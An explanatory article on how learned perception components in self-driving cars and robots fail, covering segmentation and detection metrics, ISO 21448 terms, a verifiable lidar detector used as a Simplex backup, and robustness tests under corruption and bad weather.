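# How learned perception models fail, and how safety evaluators find, document and test for those failures

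## What is a learned perception component, and what counts as a failure?

A perception component is the part of a system that turns sensor data into a description of what is present and where. In a car, it takes signals from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and reports lanes, vehicles and people. In a hospital, it outlines a tumour on a scan, and in a factory, it locates the part for a robot arm to pick up. Engineers can write such a component by hand, as a list of steps and thresholds, or train it on examples. If they train it, nobody writes down the rule it uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post.

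Learned components are accurate enough for engineers to use widely, but they still fail, often under particular conditions such as smoke, thin objects or unfamiliar surroundings. Safety evaluators judge whether a system is fit for use around people, and they try to find those conditions before someone gets hurt. To do this, they first need a definition of error, and there are several for images.

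### What the models output

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to AI metrics for radiologists, gives the example of a classifier assigning a scan a 0.95 probability of being "MRI knee" rather than "MRI hand". An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a class and a confidence score. A segmenter labels individual pixels. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, so two overlapping pedestrians merge into one "pedestrian" region. Instance segmentation also separates the two people. The region for a single object is called its mask. Promptable segmenters, such as Meta's Segment Anything (SAM), have no fixed list of classes and outline whatever a user indicates with a point, a box or a phrase.

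The confidence score usually doesn't match the probability that a detection is correct. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a paper from the car supplier Bosch, note that neural networks' confidence values are typically poorly calibrated, and that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. Whoever deploys a detector picks a confidence threshold and discards every box below it. Raising the threshold removes false detections but adds missed ones. Some pedestrians counted as missed are therefore people the network did box, for example at a confidence of 0.3 when the threshold was 0.5.

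### Training, ground truth and IoU

Training starts with images that are already labeled, usually by human annotators who drew the boxes or masks and named the classes. A program compares the network's output with these labels, computes the size of the error, called the loss, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower it. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The choice of loss matters for safety. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, does not weight mix-ups by how dangerous they are, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, even though mistaking a person for road is much worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

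Developers then score the trained model on images that they kept out of training, using the annotators' answers as ground truth. This score is commonly distorted by leakage and by imprecise ground truth. Leakage occurs when, for example, a video frame is in the training set and its near-identical neighbour is in the test set, so the score partly measures memory. Ground truth is imprecise because annotators don't outline an object the same way every time. *Boundary IoU* (2021) compares two objects, one a hundred times larger than the other, that annotators had each outlined twice independently. The two outlines disagreed by a similar margin for both objects, which suggests that the boundary of every mask is uncertain by a few pixels, whatever the mask's size.

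The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true masks divided by their combined area:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels in both masks, FP (false positives) is the number only in the prediction, and FN (false negatives) is the number only in the ground truth. A perfect mask scores 1, and a mask that doesn't overlap the ground truth scores 0. The same ratio works for boxes.

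### Four kinds of error

For detectors, IoU is also used to match outputs to objects. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) presents a toolkit for sorting detection errors that builds on this step. Each real object matches at most one detection, which must have the right class and, by default, an IoU above 0.5. Unmatched detections and objects count as errors, which the toolkit sorts using a second IoU threshold of 0.1.

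| Error | What happened | Sorting rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed detection | A real object has no usable output | No detection matches the object, and no wrong-class or wrong-outline error accounts for it |
| False detection | An output has no object of its own | IoU of 0.1 or less with every real object, or a second box on an object that already has one |
| Wrong class | The place is right and the name is wrong | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class |
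| Wrong outline | The name is right and the place or shape is off | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the same class |

The toolkit counts duplicate detections separately from detections of pure background, and has a sixth category for boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong location.

The sorting changes what a test result means. Under plain matching, a predicted box that overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU of only 0.45 counts as two errors, a false detection and a missed person, even though the detector nearly found the pedestrian. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that an autonomous system is safe, notes that in most false positives the algorithm correctly detected an object but got its position or label wrong.

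Missed detections need a separate count because they produce no output to examine. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates the probability that each box predicted by its detector is wrong. A missed object has no predicted box, so the estimate cannot cover it, and the paper reports misses separately. To interpret a detector's low error rate, a reader needs to know whether the denominator is the boxes the detector produced or the objects actually present.

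Which error is worst depends on the job. In tumour detection, Bolya and colleagues write, the class arguably matters more than the box because a doctor can correct the position by hand, whereas a slightly misplaced box can make a robot gripper fail. They measure each error type's effect by correcting only that type and recording how much the detector's mean average precision (mAP) rises. This standard benchmark score combines the share of detections that are right with the share of objects found, over all confidence levels and classes. An older toolkit corrected the error types one after another, which made background errors look dominant. When Bolya and colleagues swapped two of its steps, the apparent share of background errors shrank sharply. Their own method doesn't depend on the order of correction, but it still ranks errors by their effect on a benchmark score, and a detector's most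 dangerous error may barely change that score.

### An average score against a failure profile

Suppose an image contains two pedestrians. The near one covers 9,000 pixels and the far one 1,000. A segmenter outlines the near pedestrian perfectly and misses the far one. Then TP is 9,000, FP is 0, FN is 1,000, and

IoU = 9,000 / (9,000 + 0 + 1,000) = 0.90

The segmenter has missed one of the two people in the picture and scores 0.90. A second segmenter finds both people but loses 15% of each person's pixels around the edges. It scores 0.85, so it ranks below the first by IoU. Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels with the right label, would be even less informative. In a full-HD frame of about two million pixels, a model that finds neither pedestrian is 99.5% accurate. For this reason, *ESR Essentials* discourages using accuracy for segmentation.

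Scoring each person separately fixes the problem in this example, because the near pedestrian gets 1, the far one gets 0, and the mean is 0.5. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) recommends per-image and per-person scores of this kind, because the usual benchmark score pools the pixels of the whole test set before dividing. In one street-scene dataset, the front wheel of one car fills about 600,000 pixels, while another entire car fills about 1,000, so the wheel counts as much in the pooled score as 600 cars the size of the second. In experiments reported in *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023), mean IoU barely changed as predictions on small objects improved.

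IoU also penalises small objects more than large ones for the same boundary error. Shaving one pixel off every side of a square mask 100 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.96, but doing the same to a mask 10 pixels wide gives 0.64. *Boundary IoU* demonstrates this bias with simulated errors and adds that a stricter threshold doesn't fix it, since it penalises small objects even more.

The choice between a pooled score and a per-image average matters little for ranking models. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and found only small differences in rank between the two. But either average is close to useless for learning how a given model fails, as their worst-case scores show. On PASCAL Context, a benchmark of everyday photographs, per-image averages ranged from 46.00% to 60.17%, yet every model scored 0% on the lowest-scoring 1% of images for each class. The 0% is less alarming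 than it sounds, because for a class that appears in fewer than 200 images, the worst 1% is a single picture, so one complete miss is enough. Some of the images on which all models do badly may also be mislabeled. But small objects and difficult lighting recur among the images on which most models do badly, and evaluators can test for those conditions.

A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs under an identifiable condition. Missing one distant pedestrian in an image is a single error, but if further images show that the component misses most pedestrians smaller than 1,500 pixels, that is a failure mode. A component's failure profile is the documented set of its failure modes, with their conditions and rates.

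The distinction between systematic and incidental failures appears in *Visual Localization via Semantic Structures in Autonomous Photovoltaic Power Plant Inspection* (2025), where two learned models had to find solar panels in images from power plants. Sun reflecting off the panels left one model with an incomplete mask and made the other fail systematically. The second model also missed several panels here and there, which the study labels incidental. The study also reports results for a narrower field of view that excluded the reflection. Removing the stated condition and seeing whether the errors disappear is a simple way to check that it is the real one.

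### One example: a pedestrian segmenter in low sun

Suppose a self-driving shuttle bus in a town uses a camera and a learned segmenter to find pedestrians. On winter afternoons, when the sun is low over the road ahead, the segmenter misses a large share of the people who cross in front of the bus, though it finds nearly all of them at noon. This pattern is a failure mode, and the remaining terms describe how it arises and what it can lead to.

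ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function", with a note that "designed" here means "specified". Suppose the shuttle's ODD is "town streets, up to 40 km/h, daylight, no heavy rain". Low sun is daylight, so the shuttle is still inside its ODD when it fails to detect people in low sun. Developers can't solve this just by writing a longer ODD. Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD can only describe conditions coarsely, in terms such as weather and time of day, because the possible combinations of pixels those terms cover are practically infinite.

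Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If the developers filmed in summer, the winter sun causes a shift. Seasons, ageing sensors and changes in fashion cause shifts over time, and a new camera or different image processing can cause one overnight. A shift can occur while the system is still within its ODD, and testing may not reveal it. If the test images also come from summer, the shuttle's score stays high even if its performance drops in December.

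A functional insufficiency is a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. The shuttle has at least one performance insufficiency. Cameras can record only a limited range of brightness, and *HSI-Drive v2.0* (2024), a driving dataset, lists direct sunlight on the lens among the causes of overexposure in its images. The segmenter has also had little training on washed-out silhouettes. The specification may be insufficient too, if the developers wrote "daylight" and never set a requirement for low sun.

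A triggering condition is the circumstance in the world that turns such a limit into hazardous behaviour. Here it is the low sun ahead with a person crossing in front of it. According to ISO, the triggering condition activates the insufficiency and the component's output is then wrong, which the standard calls an "output insufficiency". The wrong output may lead the vehicle to behave hazardously, for example by failing to brake.

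A perception error does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. Radar may pick up a pedestrian whom the camera missed, or the pedestrian may already be on the far pavement. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, the car still stops. A failure mode is therefore not the same as a functional insufficiency. Under ISO's definition, a limit counts as an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves foreseeable misuse unchecked, and the standard calls it "potential" until someone has established that link. False detections can also lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway.

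### Broken, or working as built

These failures can occur without a fault in the system. Faults include a cracked lens, a loose cable or a bug that corrupts the image, and road-vehicle engineers handle them under another standard, ISO 26262. ISO wrote the 2022 standard for systems that have no such faults but still behave hazardously, for instance because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly, and it singles out machine learning as an area where this matters. ISO lists the 2022 standard as "to be revised".

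Replacing a camera with another of the same model fixes a cracked lens, but it doesn't help the shuttle in low sun, because every shuttle of that design has the same weakness. Fixing that weakness requires new training data, another sensor or a narrower ODD. ISO concedes that one could call functional insufficiencies a kind of systematic fault, but it treats the two separately because they need different countermeasures.

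Regulators face the same question on real roads. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, asks Tesla about the potential failure of its driver-assistance system, FSD, to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* lists the conditions at issue as sun glare, fog and dust. The request is part of an investigation and is not a finding of defect.

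### Thing under test, or measuring instrument

Evaluators test a perception model by comparing its output with ground truth, but they can also use a perception model to score another system. For example, a laboratory that wants to know whether a robot arm keeps its distance from people may film thousands of trials, run a segmenter over the video to find the arm and the person, and compute the gap between them. Outlining both by hand in every frame would take too long, so the laboratory uses the segmenter's masks in place of ground truth.

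When a segmenter misses a hand during its own test, its score drops at least a little. But if a laboratory is using the segmenter to score a robot, and it misses a hand next to the gripper, the laboratory records the trial as safe and the robot's score goes up.

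## How do the failures of a learned detector differ from those of a rule-based one?

For some rule-based detectors, engineers can calculate which objects the detector will miss and at what distance. Nobody can do that for a trained network of the size that cars use, so evaluators have to find its failure conditions by testing. But a rule-based detector reports every solid object it detects as an obstacle, harmless or not, and engineers' proofs about it no longer hold when one of a few physical assumptions fails.

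Depth Clustering, a lidar method by Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss in Bonn, is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### Depth Clustering, step by step

A rotating lidar carries a vertical stack of lasers that measure distances as the unit spins. The measurements form a range image, a grid of distances with one row per laser and one column per direction. In *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss work directly on this grid instead of building a 3D point cloud, which lets their program run faster than the scanner delivers data.

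The first step removes the ground. In each column, the program starts with the lowest laser, treats its return as road, and moves upwards, computing the slope of the line from each return to the one below. The slope is about 0° between two returns from a flat road and 90° between two from the back of a van. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold, for example 10°, the program marks the upper return and everything above it in that column as an obstacle.

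The second step groups the remaining returns into objects. For two neighbouring returns, the program measures the angle between the laser beam and the line that joins them. *A Technical Survey and Evaluation of Traditional Point Cloud Clustering Methods* (2021) puts the two returns in the same object if this angle is above 10°. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 m away, 30 cm in front of a wall, and the lidar takes a reading every 0.136°. Where one beam hits the pedestrian and the next hits the wall, the angle is about 4.5°, so the program separates the pedestrian from the wall. A rule that grouped all returns within half a metre of each other would merge them, which is why *A Divide-and-Merge Point Cloud Clustering Algorithm for LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation* (2021) prefers the angle.

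The angle rule fails on a long wall that runs nearly parallel to the beam. Such a wall also produces small angles, so the program cuts it into pieces. *Adaptive Denoising-Enhanced LiDAR Odometry for Degeneration Resilience in Diverse Terrains* (2023) reports that Depth Clustering is sensitive to variations in depth and to the threshold, and uses a distance-based method instead.

An engineer can spot many of a rule-based detector's failures by reading its rules, before running it on any data. *FLIC* (2020), a rule-based lidar method, removes the road by discarding every surface within 10° of horizontal. Car roofs and bonnets are also nearly horizontal, so the method adds a height check to keep them.

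### From the rules to a guaranteed minimum height

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives a "detectability model" from the ground-removal step. For each distance, the model gives the height above which the program always finds an obstacle. Finding an obstacle here means reporting something solid in the right direction and not placing it much farther away than it is. The program need not identify the object, because a car that avoids all obstacles only has to know the area they cover together.

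The derivation starts from the height of a laser beam. If the lidar sits at height H and a beam points down at an angle ξ, then at distance D the beam is at

height = H − D · tan ξ

In this example, a lidar sits 2.184 m above the road, the height Bansal and colleagues use for the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from self-driving cars. To keep the numbers simple, the example assumes that neighbouring beams are 0.3° apart and that a box with a vertical face stands 30 m away. The beam angled 4.3° below horizontal hits the road at 29.0 m, just short of the box. The beams at 4.0° and 3.7° hit the box 9 cm and 24 cm above the ground.

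If the box is taller than 24 cm, two beams land on its face, and the line between the two points they hit is vertical. The slope must therefore jump by at least 45° in a single step between the flat road and that line. This is far above the threshold, so the program cannot take the box for road. If the box is 20 cm tall, one beam lands on it. The slope from the last road return to that point is 9 cm over 95 cm, or about 5°, so the program removes the box as ground.

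Bansal and colleagues prove that an upright obstacle on flat ground is detected in exactly these two cases: two beams hit it, or one beam hits it and the slope exceeds the threshold. Repeating the calculation for every distance produces a jagged curve, because beams move on and off the obstacle as the distance changes. They then draw a straight line above the curve, which gives a rule of the form

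y ≥ ax + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar and the threshold. They plotted the curve for upright obstacles, for obstacles leaning at 60°, and for obstacles raised 27 cm off the ground like the body of a car. In all three cases it stayed below 0.5 m out to the lidar's 75 m range.

Engineers can also use the model in reverse. They start with the smallest obstacle that a safety standard requires a car to detect, and the model gives the distance at which detection is certain. They can then work out how fast the car may drive from that distance and its braking ability.

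All of this depends on conditions that the researchers state:

- Every beam that hits something solid must send back a signal strong enough to record. Dust, smoke, fog and rain break this condition, and so do extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. With a reading every 0.136°, that means between 17 and 18 cm at 75 m. A post 10 cm wide meets the condition only within about 42 m.
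- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. For the roof lidar in the Waymo data, this excludes everything nearer than 6.7 m, which other sensors have to cover.

The obstacle's surface must also be steeper than the threshold, so a low ramp-shaped object can be missed at any distance. The model proves only that the obstacle's returns survive ground removal. The grouping and noise filtering that follow could still lose or distort them.

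### A test on recorded drives

Bansal and colleagues checked the method on real data by running Depth Clustering on 16 clear-weather scenes, picked at random from the 202 in the Waymo validation set. The scenes contained 98,224 labeled obstacles. They excluded obstacles that were too close for the roof lidar to detect and those that posed no risk of collision, which left 7,565.

An automatic check passed 7,402 of these and flagged 163 as possible misses, which the researchers inspected by hand. In 153 cases they judged that the ground-truth box was larger than the real obstacle or offset from it. The other 10 showed the same vehicle in consecutive frames, which the program had split into two boxes. The researchers concluded that the detector had missed nothing.

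This agrees with the model, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of obstacles. The researchers cleared the 163 candidates themselves, and the weather was good throughout. Many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same objects in successive frames, so they are not independent trials. The researchers also did not run a neural detector on the same scenes. Their comparison with learned detectors is an argument about what people can prove, so it does not show which kind misses fewer obstacles.

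### Why a trained network has no such bound

Depth Clustering identifies the ground from a few distances and one threshold, so Bansal and colleagues could solve for the height at which its classification changes. A camera network's output depends on very many pixels and parameters, and none of the parameters represents height or distance.

To prove that a network finds every pedestrian over a metre tall within 40 m, someone would first have to define the set of all images that contain such a pedestrian, in every coat, pose, background and light. Nobody knows how to do that. Even for sets that people can define, proving simple properties of a network is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the network grows.

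Verification tools can check whether small changes to a given image can flip the network's answer, but such a proof covers only images close to that one. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Synergistic Simplex* that even these techniques do not scale to the large networks in modern driving software.

The difficulty comes more from training than from the form of the network. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) presents a network that estimates an object's position and orientation using parameters derived from the geometry of the camera and the object. Because these parameters aren't learned from data, limits on the network's error can be certified. This works for a known object with a known shape, so it doesn't extend to pedestrians.

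Learned detectors can therefore fail in ways that the rules above cannot. In the fatal 2018 crash of a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so failed to account for her path. Depth Clustering does not classify objects, so it cannot make this error. Conversely, a network that has learned to recognise kerbside boxes may well detect the 20 cm box that Depth Clustering removes as road. Because the two kinds of detector tend to fail on different things, engineers have a reason to run both.

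### Perception Simplex: rules as a backup

In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture for control systems, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over from a more capable one when the system nears an unsafe state. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to obstacle detection. Its "mission layer" does the normal driving and is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's self-driving software, which uses neural networks. Its "safety layer" runs Depth Clustering on the lidar data.

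Whenever either layer updates its list of objects, the safety layer checks each obstacle on its own list. If the mission layer has also reported the obstacle, the safety layer does nothing. Otherwise, it brakes if the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop.

A backup of this kind only prevents a collision if the car is slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. The highest safe speed is

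v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's strongest safe braking, L is the delay for computing, and D is the distance available for stopping. In the simulated test the researchers set a to 7.5 m/s² and L to 0.01 s, with a parked car whose back was 0.75 m high. The result was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. Working backwards, D is only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar reaches 100 m. Its 32 lasers are about 1.3° apart on average, and the gaps between the beams widen with distance.

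The value for L is optimistic. The longest delays the researchers measured in the safety layer were 38 ms for detection and about 10 ms for handling the fault. Those figures lower the safe speed only to about 17.4 m/s, but they leave out the time spent waiting for input.

The researchers then placed a vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead of the simulated car and started the car at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. They ran 2,400 simulations in three versions: Apollo alone, full braking from the first moment, and Perception Simplex with the obstacle deleted from Apollo's detections. At starting speeds below the limit, Perception Simplex produced the same outcomes as immediate full braking, including when the obstacle was too close for any car to stop (a car doing 15 m/s needs 15 m). Above the limit, Perception Simplex collided more often than immediate braking, but it still stopped safely in some runs, partly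 because false alarms had made it brake early.

These simulations measure how the system responds to a missed obstacle, not how often Apollo misses one. There are few direct comparisons between the layers. Depth Clustering took 7 ms on average, compared with 69 ms for the mission layer's segmentation network, and in one run with an obstacle in the next lane, the safety layer detected it first.

A network's answer can be right but come too late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that the usual software and hardware for running networks optimise average delay but leave the worst-case delay highly variable. They put the networks in one isolated part of the computer and the safety monitor and backup controller in another. They report that, in tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, switching to the backup prevented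 faults caused by the learned component.

### False alarms, fog and plastic bags

Perception Simplex acts only on obstacles that the mission layer has missed. If a deer jumps in front of the car and Apollo detects it, the safety layer does not intervene, even if Apollo then hits the deer, since swerving might be worse. Depth Clustering lacks the information to make such a choice, and it cannot distinguish a plastic bag from a rock. The detectability model makes this worse in a sense, because in the example above, a stationary bag 40 cm tall with a steep enough side is certain to count as an obstacle at 30 m. If the mission layer leaves the bag out of its list because it is harmless, the safety layer brakes for it, which can be dangerous on a fast road.

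A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, whether the detector is rule-based or a neural network. *HALO* (2025) describes a driverless racing car that combines rule-based clustering, a neural detector and radar. The car may swerve for an obstacle that appears for a fraction of a second if the threshold is too loose, or fail to detect a real competitor if it is too strict. A middle value makes both errors less common but does not eliminate them.

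Bad weather can break the condition that every beam returns. Particles in the air can weaken a beam until the lidar records nothing, or reflect it early, so that the program reports an obstacle where there is only fog. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. The simulated car's lidar would then have a range of 10 m in haze, for which the formula allows a speed of about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. In dense fog the range would be 1 m, but the lowest laser first reaches the road 3.9 m from the car, so the third condition fails too and the formula can't give a safe speed.

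The rule-based detector therefore fails badly in fog, but engineers can predict the failure from the visibility. A car that measures visibility can slow down or not drive at all. This safeguard is harder to build for a learned detector, because someone first has to discover which conditions to measure.

### Letting the rules use the network's output

The worst false alarms in Perception Simplex come from treating every nearby obstacle as if it were in the car's path. To reduce them, *Synergistic Simplex* gives the safety layer the lane boundaries that the learned layer has estimated. The safety layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. Safety engineers usually forbid such use of unverified information, but Bansal and colleagues think it is acceptable provided the information comes from a function that neither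 feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it.

They tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a learned driving model whose reaction to obstacles they had suppressed. They ran each design ten times per scenario.

| Scenario | Learned model alone | Perception Simplex | With lane information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle in the car's lane | 10 collisions | No collisions, no routes finished | No collisions, no routes finished |
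| Obstacle in the next lane | No collisions, 10 routes finished | No collisions, 1 route finished | No collisions, 7 routes finished |

The lane information recovered most of the lost journeys, but the successful runs took about 15 seconds, against 10.5 for the learned model alone. In a separate simulator, the researchers tried the reverse link, in which the safety layer passes the missed obstacle to a planner that can choose a new path. The car completed 29 of 39 runs without an emergency stop.

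Both tests assume stationary obstacles and working sensors. The lane test also assumes correct lane detection, which is its weak point. Bansal and colleagues write that faulty lane detection adds no new failure modes compared with Perception Simplex, but by their own formulas the risk is higher than with that system when lane and obstacle detection fail together. If every fault had a 50% chance of passing along each link, the chance of an unsafe decision would be 75% without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with the lane information. A patch of glare could disrupt lane and obstacle detection at once, because in the test one learned model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data.

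### What an evaluator can claim for each

An evaluator can claim that Depth Clustering's ground removal will not discard an obstacle above a stated height if the air is clear, the obstacle is wide and steep enough, and there is road in front of it. The evaluator then has to show that these conditions hold wherever the system drives, which is not trivial even in good weather. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts physical models such as lidar ray tracing, which are tractable to verify, with the randomness of real sensing, such as reflected lidar rays. The claim also covers only missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the Waymo scenes, and nobody can derive one from the detectability model, so evaluators have to measure it as they would for a network.

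A claim about a learned detector's reliability is statistical from the start. If the detector found all of 7,565 independently sampled obstacles, an evaluator could state with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 0.04% of obstacles drawn from the same source. The claim would be weaker if the sample included repeated sightings of the same objects.

Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for the size of an error, such as the error in a measured distance. The evaluator collects, say, 99 scenes with known answers and takes the 95th smallest of the detector's errors as the bound. For a new scene from the same source, the error stays within that bound with at least 95% probability, regardless of how the network works. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) computes separate bounds for different regions of the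 system's state, because perception errors vary with the state. More regions give tighter bounds, but each region's bound has its own chance of being wrong, and these chances add up.

Both claims depend mainly on the condition "from the same source." A bound that the shuttle bus's makers compute from summer scenes is not guaranteed to hold in December.

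## Under which conditions do segmenters and detectors lose accuracy?

Winter brings low sun, snow, fog, early darkness and dark coats, and each can reduce a detector's accuracy for a different reason. Evaluators can't test for winter as a single condition, so they sort distribution shifts by what has changed and measure each kind differently.

| What changes | Example for the shuttle bus | How evaluators measure the effect |
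| --- | --- | --- |
| Image quality (noise, blur, compression) | Vibration blurs the camera image | Damage clean test images with a program and compare the scores |
| Weather and light | Fog settles on the route | Score the model on real images from that condition |
| Place or camera | The operator moves the bus to another city | Train on one dataset and test on another |
| Object types | A cow stands on the road, and the segmenter has no class for it | Show the model unknown objects and check whether it flags their pixels |
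| Mix of familiar objects | A school opens, and most pedestrians are now children in groups | Score each slice (a subset of the test data that shares a describable property) and weight the scores by the new mix |

Images with added noise take much less work to prepare than images of real fog. When a program adds noise to an image, nothing in the scene moves, so the old labels stay valid. Testing on a foggy street requires new images and new labels, which are hard to draw because of the fog.

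### Damaging clean images on purpose

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted a corruption test for image classifiers to detectors. The evaluator first scores the detector on clean test images. A program then damages every image in 15 fixed ways at five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged copies of the test set. The corruptions include noise, blur, imitation weather such as fog and snow, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. The evaluator scores the detector on each copy and computes

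mPC = sum of the 75 scores / 75

rPC = mPC / score on the clean images

where mPC is the mean performance under corruption and rPC is the relative performance. Developers may not train on any of the 15 corruptions, because the test concerns damage that the training data did not contain.

On corrupted images, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector at the time, kept about 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC and 50% on COCO, both collections of everyday photographs. On Cityscapes, a set of daytime street scenes from 50 cities with many small objects, its mAP fell from 36.4 to 12.2, a third of its clean score.

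A higher rPC does not always mean that a detector loses fewer points to corruption. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger backbone (the part of the network that turns pixels into features), its clean score on COCO rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4. Both versions lost about 18 points to corruption, but rPC rose from 50% to 57% because the larger version had a higher clean score.

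The average also doesn't show which corruptions lowered accuracy most. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but lowers accuracy far more than fog or brightness, which change nearly every pixel but leave local structure intact. Across the corruptions, the detector did slightly better on those that changed the pixels most. An evaluator who chooses test conditions by how bad the images look will therefore choose some of the wrong ones, and needs all 75 scores for a failure profile.

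### Driving the same route twice

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 real images from Switzerland, about a thousand each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The researchers drove each route again in clear daylight and matched the two recordings by GPS. Every image therefore has a clear-daylight partner, but the pairs do not show the same street in all four conditions.

Annotators first marked only what they could identify in the bad-weather image, then used its clear partner image and the original video to fill in the rest. Labeling took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

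Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet, a segmentation network, on either Cityscapes or the bad-weather images themselves, and measured its mean IoU in percent.

| HRNet trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes (clear days) | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| ACDC (bad weather) | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

The network scored 80.4 on clear Cityscapes images and 45 points lower on ACDC images. Training on similar images recovered about 40 of those points. A version trained on both datasets scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so in this experiment improving bad-weather accuracy did not reduce good-weather accuracy. Night remained the hardest condition even with suitable training.

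Bad weather may not account for all of the 45-point drop, because the streets and the camera changed too. *BTSeg* (2023) notes that ACDC originally had masks only for the bad-weather images. Without good-weather masks, nobody could score the network on the same Swiss streets in good weather, which would have separated the effect of the weather from that of the place.

The ranking of the networks also changed. Sakaridis and colleagues trained five networks only on Cityscapes. On ACDC, HRNet came fourth of the five, and RefineNet, an older network, came first with 43.7. After training on ACDC, HRNet was well ahead of RefineNet. A developer who picks a network by its clear-weather score may therefore pick one that does poorly in conditions it wasn't trained on.

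Mean IoU is also a poor guide to which condition is most dangerous. The researchers trained another network, DeepLabv3+, separately for each condition. Its mean IoU was lowest at night, at 59.2 against 68.7 in fog. But its IoU for people was lowest in fog, at 53.5 against 67.4 at night and 78.2 in snow. The researchers suggest that fog lowers the contrast of distant people, who already cover few pixels. That is plausible, but the four sets come from different drives, so people may also stand farther away in the foggy images.

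Sakaridis and colleagues limited each recording to a single condition, but in practice conditions can occur together. *BTSeg* uses the ACG benchmark as a test, and its 922 images include combinations such as rain at night.

Evaluators measure the effect of a new place or camera separately from that of bad weather by training on one dataset and testing on another. Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, describes a comparison in which networks designed for pedestrian detection did poorly after even small shifts, while general-purpose detectors did much better. The specialised designs had probably adapted to the datasets their developers used to compare them.

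### Artificial weather and real weather

Michaelis and colleagues checked whether the corruption test predicts what happens in real rain and snow, using BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images and tested it on rainy and snowy ones, then trained it on daytime images and tested it at night. The mAP was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. In the second experiment, it fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. These losses are much smaller than the two thirds that the same type of detector lost on the corrupted Cityscapes images. However, the datasets differ, and many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road.

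In Michaelis and colleagues' fog test, mAP fell from 36.4 to 18.7 at the highest fog density. The images came from Foggy Cityscapes, which the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) lists among the datasets made by adding a fog layer to clear images. The fog is therefore simulated, although Michaelis and colleagues treat it as natural. It is simulated more carefully than the fog in the corruption test.

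The paper's best evidence for a link between performance on artificial corruption and in real bad weather comes from a training method. Adding copies of the training images repainted with the textures of paintings, which pushes the network to rely less on texture, improved the detector in both cases. The gain was 5 points on the corrupted Cityscapes images, but only 0.4 in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night on BDD100K. This shows that one training method improved both results, which is a weaker finding than showing that a score on artificial snow predicts a score on real snow.

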